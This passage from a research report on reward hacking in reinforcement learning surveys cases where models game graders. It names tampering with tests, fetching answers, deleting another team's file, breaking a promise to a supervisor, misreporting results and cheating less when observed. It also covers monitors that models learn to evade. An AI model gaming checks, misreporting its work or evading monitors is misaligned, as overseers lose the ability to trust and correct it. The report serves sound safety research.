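He et al. also selected tasks by difficulty, though they don't say whether they were already doing this when the hacks appeared. Before training, they had the model attempt each task four times. They dropped the tasks it solved every time, kept about 5,000 with mixed results, and added 1,000 that it had failed every time.

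Those 1,000 tasks made up about a sixth of the training set. Fetching the correct code would have had its largest advantage on them, because few honest attempts would pass. The model could solve some of them, since a task it solves 20 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of four failures in a row. Exploits could also have looked like skill in the selection. If the model fetched the correct code in 10 percent of its attempts at an otherwise unsolvable task, the task would have a 34 percent chance of mixed results in four attempts.

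A training run can also give some rollouts extra weight by accident. One rollout can become several training samples when the software running an agent summarizes its history or passes work to a second agent. In He and colleagues' coding runs, each rollout produced 2.4 samples on average. If the algorithm averages over samples, a rollout split into three counts three times as much as one left whole. Whether this helps an exploit depends on how long the exploit takes. Fetching a finished solution probably takes fewer steps than debugging, so that exploit would tend to get less weight. He and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over whole rollouts.

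The table compares these three cases. "Not reported" means that the description of the exploit doesn't include the information.

| Case | Exploit | How it came to light | Speed of spread | Algorithm | Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race (2016) | Circling to hit reappearing targets | During work on an internal benchmark | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gaia2 (2026) | Confusing the judge with code | During reinforcement learning experiments | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
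| Agent Lightning (2026) | Fetching the correct source code | AI agents read recorded rollouts | Not reported | GRPO | Tasks chosen by difficulty, but unclear whether before the hacks appeared |

### Coding agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI researchers described coding agents that had learned to bypass the tests that determined their reward, for example by ending a program before all the tests had run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the agents stated their intention to hack in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. These statements made the exploits much easier to find.

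However, a model doesn't always write down such thoughts. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. These included episodes where the model had written nothing about grading.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers deliberately made reward hacking more likely. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew to be vulnerable, drawn from the company's real training runs. They counted hacking as starting at the step where more than 2 percent of attempts contained a successful hack. Around that point, the model began to do worse on all six of their misalignment tests.

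The comparison run used the same coding tasks but discouraged hacking, so it shows the effect of rewarding hacks, not of selecting samples differently. The documents probably made the model more likely to try a hack, and the choice of tasks made hacks more likely to succeed. Both increase exposure to successful hacks, so the study can't show how soon hacking would have begun in an ordinary run.

### Why published cases can't show a speedup

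Reward hacking does not require prioritized replay, since planted exploits spread under plain GRPO. The recorded cases add little to this because most descriptions omit how the run selected its samples. Even if a case clearly used uniform sampling, a matched run with prioritization would be needed to tell whether prioritization would have made the hacking start sooner, and none of these cases has one.

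Collecting more cases would not solve the problem, because people publish only the exploits that someone noticed. Among published cases, the ratio of runs with prioritization to runs without it equals

(ratio among all runs) × (ratio of hacking rates) × (ratio of the chances that someone notices and publishes a hack)

Suppose half of all runs use prioritization, and engineers publish 24 cases of reward hacking from runs with it and 16 from runs without it. Hacking then seems 1.5 times as common with prioritization. But if people are 1.5 times as likely to notice and publish a hack from a prioritized run, the true hacking rates are equal. If they are twice as likely, hacking is less common with prioritization. Such a difference in reporting is plausible, because an exploit that spreads quickly appears in more rollouts and is easier to see.

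Some exploits, such as a command that downloads source code, are also much easier to spot in a log than others, such as a slightly misleading answer. Anyone who saw the boat's high score without watching it race would have thought it was succeeding. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators looking for loopholes in their tests now need to consider that models may have had chances to learn hacking strategies during training.

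Published cases are also a poor guide to how fast an exploit spreads. Engineers usually fix a flaw soon after they notice it, so nobody sees how far the exploit would have spread. Only runs in which they noticed the flaw late would show the exploit's full course.

Agent Lightning would be a good setting for a direct test. Its code and training scripts are public, and researchers could count many of the attempts to fetch the correct code with simple searches of the logs. They could restore the original flaw in an isolated copy of the environment, train with and without prioritization, and compare the counts at each step.

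### Reasoning about the grader increases during training

Training can also make a model think more about how people or programs will grade it, without much visible hacking. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, written with Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI. The paper examined a stage of training that aimed to improve the capabilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training.

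*Metagaming* means reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. One example is reasoning about whether hidden tests would catch the model's workaround for a requirement. Metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. One type, reasoning that a scenario looked like an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests, although the training included no such tests.

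In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. But the researchers observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over the same period.

Training also reinforces any thoughts about the grader in a successful rollout. If those thoughts are more common in high-advantage rollouts, prioritization could strengthen them before an exploit appears. No one has tested this, and the study doesn't compare ways of selecting samples.

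In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested whether o3's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

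| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the much larger difference at the late checkpoint is not due to chance. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite.

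Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four checkpoints on 14 coding tests. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often on average. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

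Following the grader seems to be related to reward hacking, though they are not the same, because the grader may reward exactly what the designers want. Training to hack rewards raised the average effect of the grader's preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results compare earlier and later versions from a single training run. They are evidence that more reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to the grader. They don't show whether favoring high-advantage samples would have made this happen sooner.

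### Lower cheating rates in some of the newest models

Finished models now differ widely in how often they cheat. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. It counts behavior such as tampering with the scorer or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

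InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives reward hacking rates for several models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If the test consisted of 25 scenarios with five attempts each, 0.8 percent would be a single hack in 125 attempts. The difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent could then easily be chance, but the difference between either and 50 percent could not. The test compares models from different companies at one point in time, so it doesn't show that cheating has fallen. It also can't show whether the low rates come from better verifiers, safety training or a different choice of training samples.

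Results also depend on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model may also cheat less because it knows someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an artificial environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

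These results are tentative and come from one environment. In a wider set of tests, peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

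## Safeguards built into sample selection

A selection rule can also counter exploits by giving them less weight than honest successes or by flagging them for a closer check. Either approach requires telling the two apart, which is hard to do from the advantage, the TD error or the acceptance rate, because all three come from the reward and an accepted exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer.

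### Why rewards and logs aren't enough

Moya and colleagues proved the extent of this limit. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. A safeguard may use the whole training record, meaning every prompt, response and reward, the policy's parameters and gradients, and anything calculated from these. The record contains no other evidence about which answers are correct.

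Imagine two training runs with the same starting policy, verifier and random numbers. In run A, every answer that the verifier accepts is correct. In run B, some of those same answers are wrong. Training then goes like this:

1. Both policies get the same prompt and write the same response.
2. The verifier gives both responses the same reward.
3. The algorithm makes the same update, so the two policies are still identical at the next step.

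The records therefore never differ, however long training lasts. An alarm based on the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate in run B equals its false-alarm rate in run A (Proposition 4.1).

Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help to identify them. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of program, X and Y, and engineers know that one kind is an exploit but not which. The record is the same in either case, so a monitor that relies only on the record labels a given program the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them. If the monitor assigns labels at random, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time (Proposition 4.2).

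Proposition 4.3 extends the argument to show that no safeguard limited to the record can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. Such a safeguard would have to make Y rarer without making X rarer if Y is the exploit, and do the opposite if X is. But the record is the same in both cases, so the safeguard makes the same update and cannot meet both requirements.

The proof shows that such a safeguard can't be guaranteed to work, but one may still work on a particular task. The proof also leaves out the meaning of the responses. Anyone who understands the task has extra information about correctness and can see that the hard-coded prime function doesn't compute primes.

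A KL penalty adds no such information. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is K, the probability of an exploit can rise or fall by at most √(K/2) from its starting value. At K = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. At K = 2, it is 100 points, so the bound no longer restricts the probability.

### Capping large advantages

Engineers can weaken prioritization without any extra information by lowering α, capping the largest advantages or, in a replay buffer, applying the full importance-sampling correction and a short age limit. These measures should slow the learning of an exploit that depends on large advantages, but they should also slow the learning of legitimate successes that are equally rare.

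In the earlier example, five of the ten lone successes among 100 accepted rollouts were exploits, and plain GRPO gave those five 14 percent of the positive update weight. Capping every advantage at 1 would cut their share to 6 percent, but it would do the same to the five honest lone successes, which solve the problems the policy finds hardest.

Losing honest successes can itself make hacking start sooner. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the tests. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the rewritten versions. After about 10 steps they went back to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing them with code that only printed results and so could never fail.

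The researchers then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest period before hacking took over. Unlike this limit, a general cap on advantages would also weaken exploits, so the experiment doesn't show that a general cap would backfire. It does show that honest successes hold back hacking, so a cap that weakens them would reduce that check on hacking as well as slow learning.

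A rule could also treat an unusually large advantage as suspicious. It might lower the probability of any word that the policy already favors and that scores far above the alternatives, on the assumption that a few words rarely make honest writing much better. This could work against a rewarded keyword. But the decisive step in a difficult proof can also have an unusually large advantage, and it can't always be distinguished from a keyword using only rewards and probabilities.

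### Correcting the update with audits

An *audit* is a more reliable check of an accepted answer, such as a human review or a much larger set of tests. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the update. In the simplest version, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make the audited exploits less likely and adds it to the ordinary update. This can also make correct answers rarer, because they depend on the same parameters as the exploits.

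Their *projected audit correction* avoids this by removing any part of the change that would affect the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, so a change that makes exploits rarer without affecting the acceptance rate must make correct answers more common by the same amount.

Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, which is the direction of ordinary training, and let ∇h be the gradient of the probability of an exploit. The correction is

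u = −λP∇h

where P removes the component along g, and λ sets the strength. Theorem 5.1 assumes that audits cover every exploit the policy produces. Exploits then become rarer and correct answers more common whenever

λ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h · g

The left side is how fast the correction reduces exploits, and the right side is how fast ordinary training increases them.

The theorem also limits the hacked share s over time:

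s(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) s(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper bound on how strongly the verifier's rewards favor exploits over correct answers, and κ is a lower bound on how effective the correction is. Suppose λκ = 1 and D = 0.4. If the hacked share starts at 50 percent, it is at most 12 percent at t = 3, and the bound eventually falls to 10 percent. Doubling λ would lower that final bound to 5 percent. As long as the rewards keep favoring exploits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

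Auditing every answer takes a lot of work, but auditing a random sample can be enough. If the algorithm audits each accepted answer with probability ρ, it can weight each exploit it finds by 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.25, each one counts four times, which on average makes up for the exploits that weren't audited. The estimate becomes noisier as ρ falls. It also misses any exploit that has no chance of being audited, which is a risk when audits are ordered by priority.

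Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which a small model could pass by copying a wrong hint.

| Training | Correct answers | Accepted exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, one quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
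| Simple correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction, one quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Each result after training is an average over five runs of 320 responses. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for all of them. The projection helped mainly early on. With full audits, after five rounds, 85 percent of answers were correct with the projection and 66 percent without it, but the simple correction was at least as accurate by the end.

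These effects are large, but the audits were always right and the task was favorable. The researchers had trained the model on correct solutions before GRPO, so it could already solve the task, and the correction only had to shift it from one familiar behavior to another. On a problem the policy can't yet solve, making the exploit rarer would mostly lead to failures.

### Checking surprising rewards before learning from them

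Prioritized replay responds to a surprising reward by replaying it more often. Opryshko and colleagues do nearly the opposite in Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), where a surprising reward triggers a check before the agent may learn from it. MCVL works with agents that keep a replay buffer and learn the value of states and actions. The agent also learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. When a new transition arrives, MCVL proceeds as follows:

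1. If the reward is close to the prediction, it adds the transition to the buffer without a check.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the current buffer, and the other trains on the buffer plus the new transition, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both resulting policies for a fixed number of steps from several starting states. It scores them with the original agent's reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
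4. If the policy that learned from the new transition scores at least as well, the transition goes into the buffer. If it scores worse, MCVL discards the transition and restarts the episode.

This works because the estimates are frozen. In one environment, an agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent steps on it. A policy trained on that reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. The frozen reward model has not yet learned that the cell gives 5 points, so it gives this policy a low score.

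The researchers tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

| Environment | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upward | Keep stepping on a faulty cell that pays 5 points |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
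| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds, not rocks, to the goal | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 points |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for a 50-point bonus |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk | Trigger a sensor fault through hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | Trigger a sensor fault by running fast with the front low |

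The ordinary agents learned the exploits. In all seven environments, the final performance of agents with MCVL on the intended task, averaged over 10 runs, was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with the task, MCVL admitted every transition.

The check's reliability depends on the frozen estimates. If the estimate for each policy is off by at most ε, the comparison between them can be off by up to 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. For example, suppose ε is 3 and the true return is 20 without the transition and 12 with it. The estimate without it is at least 17 and the estimate with it is at most 15, so MCVL correctly rejects the transition. If the true return with the transition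 were 16 instead, MCVL might wrongly accept it.

To get accurate estimates, MCVL needs initial experience without hacking. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions with the exploit removed, which requires knowing about the exploit in advance. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. In Tomato Watering, the check worked only with a simulator that tracked whether the tomatoes were really wet.

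Each check takes 2l updates and 2kn simulated steps, where l is the number of updates per copy, k the number of starting states and n the number of steps from each. With l = 1,000, k = 20 and n = 50, checking a single transition takes 2,000 updates and 2,000 simulated steps. Training two copies of a large language model for every surprising rollout would take far too much compute, although engineers could perhaps check a whole batch at once.

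The rule in step 1 avoids most of this overhead but can miss some exploits. If a policy already passes a kind of task most of the time, another pass is unsurprising, so an exploit on such a task could enter the buffer unchecked. An accepted exploit on a hard task would be surprising, so MCVL would check the same rollouts that advantage-based replay favors.

### Lowering the advantage of suspicious rollouts

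*From Rebound to Remedy* proposes *Advantage Modification*, which checks for signs of hacking in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence favored a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other favored doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction", which correctly classified the other 20.

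During GRPO, the method measures how strongly each rollout's activations point in this direction and compares the score with the rest of the group. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's score exceeds the group average. If z is positive, the better of two versions multiplies the rollout's reward by

1 − ασ(z)

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets the strength. The algorithm then calculates advantages from the changed rewards.

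A successful hack in these experiments earned 3.5 points, and a program that ran but failed its tests earned 0.5. At α = 1, a hack with z = 1 keeps 27 percent of its reward, or 0.9 points, which is still more than a failed program earns. At α = 2, its reward falls to −1.6. The measured hacking rate of one model, Phi-4-mini, fell from 84 percent at α = 1 to 25 percent at α = 2. This suggests that shrinking a hack's reward does little to reduce hacking until the reward drops below that of a failed program.

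| Model | Hacking rate without a safeguard | With Advantage Modification (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% |

The researchers chose α using results from Phi-4-mini, so the other three models are a fairer test. A simpler method, which penalized rollouts that another language model judged to be hacks, came fairly close, with 31.6 percent for Phi-4-mini and 23.6 percent for Llama. With Advantage Modification, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 percent of test problems without hacking, compared with 1.2 percent without a safeguard and 15.2 percent when trained with no chance to hack.

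Because scores are compared only within a group, the safeguard can miss hacks and penalize honest solutions. If all the rollouts in a group are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. If none are, an honest solution with a slightly above-average score loses nearly all of its reward at α = 2. The second problem seems to have been mild in practice, because accuracy fell only from 15.2 to 15.0 percent when Phi-4-mini trained with the safeguard but couldn't hack.

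A model might also learn to hack without activating the shortcut direction. The researchers found that this direction hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without hacking. They don't report the same check for models trained with the penalty, which puts more pressure on the direction to change.

### Dropping or penalizing flagged rollouts

Once a monitor flags a rollout as a hack, the algorithm can drop it from the update or penalize it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two approaches on LeetCode problems with Qwen3-4B. The model could pass by defining its own version of the test function. It tried this in 0.09 percent of its answers before training. When trained without a safeguard, it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps and by the end hacked on 79 percent of test problems. Michael Clark, who uses the code, reports in a comment on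 Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* that the setup replicates.

With a monitor that was always right, penalizing hacks kept the hacking rate at about zero, and dropping them kept it at 0.9 percent. Hacking rose slowly in the runs with dropping, even though no hack contributed to an update, because the model was still learning from correct answers that also replaced the test function. These answers weren't hacks, because they passed the real tests, but they reinforced the habit of replacing the test function, which hacking requires and a penalty directly discourages.

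The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. One was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and another was a language model used as a judge. With the probe, penalties prevented hacking in all three runs, while dropping failed in one. The judge caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks, but it classified only about half of the rollouts correctly during training. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but dropping failed in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in four runs with dropping and one with penalties.

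The rewards help explain this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and a typical failure earned 0.5. If a monitor catches a share d of the hacks and subtracts a penalty P from each, the average hack earns

3.5 − dP

For the average hack to earn less than 0.5, the penalty P must be greater than 3/d, where d is the detection rate. Wong and colleagues set P at 3, which is slightly too small even at d = 0.9, where the average hack earns 0.8. Hacking took over for this reason in one run with a 90 percent accurate monitor. A penalty of 3.4 would have been enough at that detection rate, but at d = 0.5 it would have to exceed 6.

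Dropping flagged rollouts has no such threshold. A hack that the monitor misses keeps its full 3.5 points, and one that it catches has no effect, so the net incentive is always to hack. Dropping many rollouts also leaves a smaller batch, in which each missed hack has more weight. In one run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts, and most of the remaining ones were hacks.

Penalties also teach the model to avoid honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags, whereas dropping those answers from training only wastes them. At the same monitor accuracy, runs that dropped flagged answers scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding problems than runs that penalized them.

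*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a later study, recommends dropping flagged responses rather than penalizing them when the monitor is a probe. It tested the same model on coding, medical conversations and short biographies, and found that models can learn to evade even very accurate monitors. Monitors that reveal more to the model during training suppress hacking better, but models also evade them more often. A penalty reveals more than dropping does, because the model learns which responses the monitor flags.

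It also recommends setting monitors to catch nearly all hacks, even if that causes many false alarms. Redesigned monitors cut hacking in the medical and biography tasks from 70–100 percent to zero. But no method in the study fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. Adding easier problems to the training data could also reduce hacking, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits spread only on hard prompts.

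### Clean outputs can still teach hacking

Even a perfect filter may not prevent reward hacking if it checks only the final answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong. The model could pass that test only by adding a special case to its program. When told to pass the tests at any cost, it did this in 28 percent of its answers.

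The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and used a language model to remove any remaining hacks. They also removed by hand two or three hacks the language model had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining answers, but left out the instructions that had encouraged hacking. The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instructions in the training data, hacking fell.

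The reasoning before the honest answers may explain this. Half of it mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. Training on these answers taught the model to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to. The slow rise in hacking under a perfect monitor in the LeetCode experiments is similar, because a related habit survived the filter there too.

The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, leaving out the instructions led to more hacking than keeping them. The researchers didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Ordinary reinforcement learning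 doesn't usually change the prompt between sampling and training.

The result suggests checking the reasoning as well as the answer in best-of-n training and replay. But a model trained to pass a check on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions, as models have learned to evade other monitors.

### Sending the highest-priority rollouts to audit

A prioritized run already ranks its rollouts, so engineers could use the ranking to decide which ones to audit. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a training step has 32 groups of eight rollouts, and the verifier accepts 100 of the 256. Engineers can audit 20 rollouts per step, and each audit has an 80 percent chance of catching an exploit if the rollout contains one.

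Early in training, 10 of the 100 accepted rollouts are lone successes, and five of those are exploits. The other 90 come from groups with five successes each, and nine of those 90 rollouts are exploits. Later, after the exploit has spread, 12 groups contain seven accepted exploits each, 84 in total, and the other 16 accepted rollouts are honest lone successes.

| Which rollouts to audit | Early: exploits caught (of 14) | Early: share of exploits' update weight caught | Late: exploits caught (of 84) | Late: share of exploits' update weight caught |
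|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 2.2 | 16% | 13.4 | 16% |
| 20 with the highest advantages | 4.8 | 55% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10 with the highest advantages, 10 at random from the rest | 4.8 | 55% | 7.5 | 9% |

Early on, auditing by priority catches about twice as many exploits as random auditing, and the exploits it catches carry more than three times as much update weight. Once the exploit is common, its advantage is small and the highest-priority rollouts are ones that don't use it, so priority audits do much worse than random ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar change in the LeetCode runs where auditing failed.

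The ranking should use the signed advantage, not the absolute value that many replay rules use. Otherwise, some of the later audits would go to the 12 rejected rollouts with an advantage of −2.65, which can't be accepted exploits.

Splitting the budget protects against the late failure and gives every accepted rollout some chance of an audit. Engineers can then also use the results to estimate how common exploits are. In the early batch, each of the 90 ordinary successes has a one-in-nine chance of an audit, so an exploit found there counts as nine. The estimate averages 11.2 exploits, or 80 percent of the true 14. If the estimate rises from step to step, engineers should shift more of the budget to random audits. If they measured exposure before training, they could also start with a larger budget where exposure is high.

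The reward for a caught exploit matters as much as the ranking. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure 0 and a caught exploit −1. In the early batch, every lone success is audited and an audit catches 80% of exploits, so a lone exploit earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. That is worse than failing, so training discourages the exploit on hard prompts. If a caught exploit earned 0, the average would be 0.2, which is still better than failing. With 20 random audits, the average would be 0.68 even with the −1 penalty.

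On prompts where five of eight rollouts pass, the audits catch only 9 percent of exploits, so an exploit still earns an average reward of 0.82 and can keep spreading. But its advantage on those prompts is small, and honest answers compete with it.

Auditing by priority also concentrates false alarms on rare honest successes. If an audit wrongly flags 5 percent of correct answers, priority audits penalize one of the five honest lone successes about every four steps, compared with about every 20 steps for random audits. Engineers could have a second auditor confirm each flag on a lone success before applying the penalty.

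The most serious risk is that the 20 percent of exploits the auditor misses are all of one kind. Suppose the auditor always recognizes a program that rewrites the tests but never one that hard-codes the answers. The penalties make rewriting rarer, while a hard-coded solution that is the only success in its group still gets an advantage of 2.65. As hard-coding takes over, the detection rate falls from 80 percent toward zero. Wong and colleagues saw a similar decline in runs where hacking broke out despite a monitor. The monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* therefore recommends choosing judges that are robust and make different mistakes from one another, as well as considering their accuracy. A second auditor that checks some of the rollouts the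 first one passed would help only if it can recognize hard-coding.
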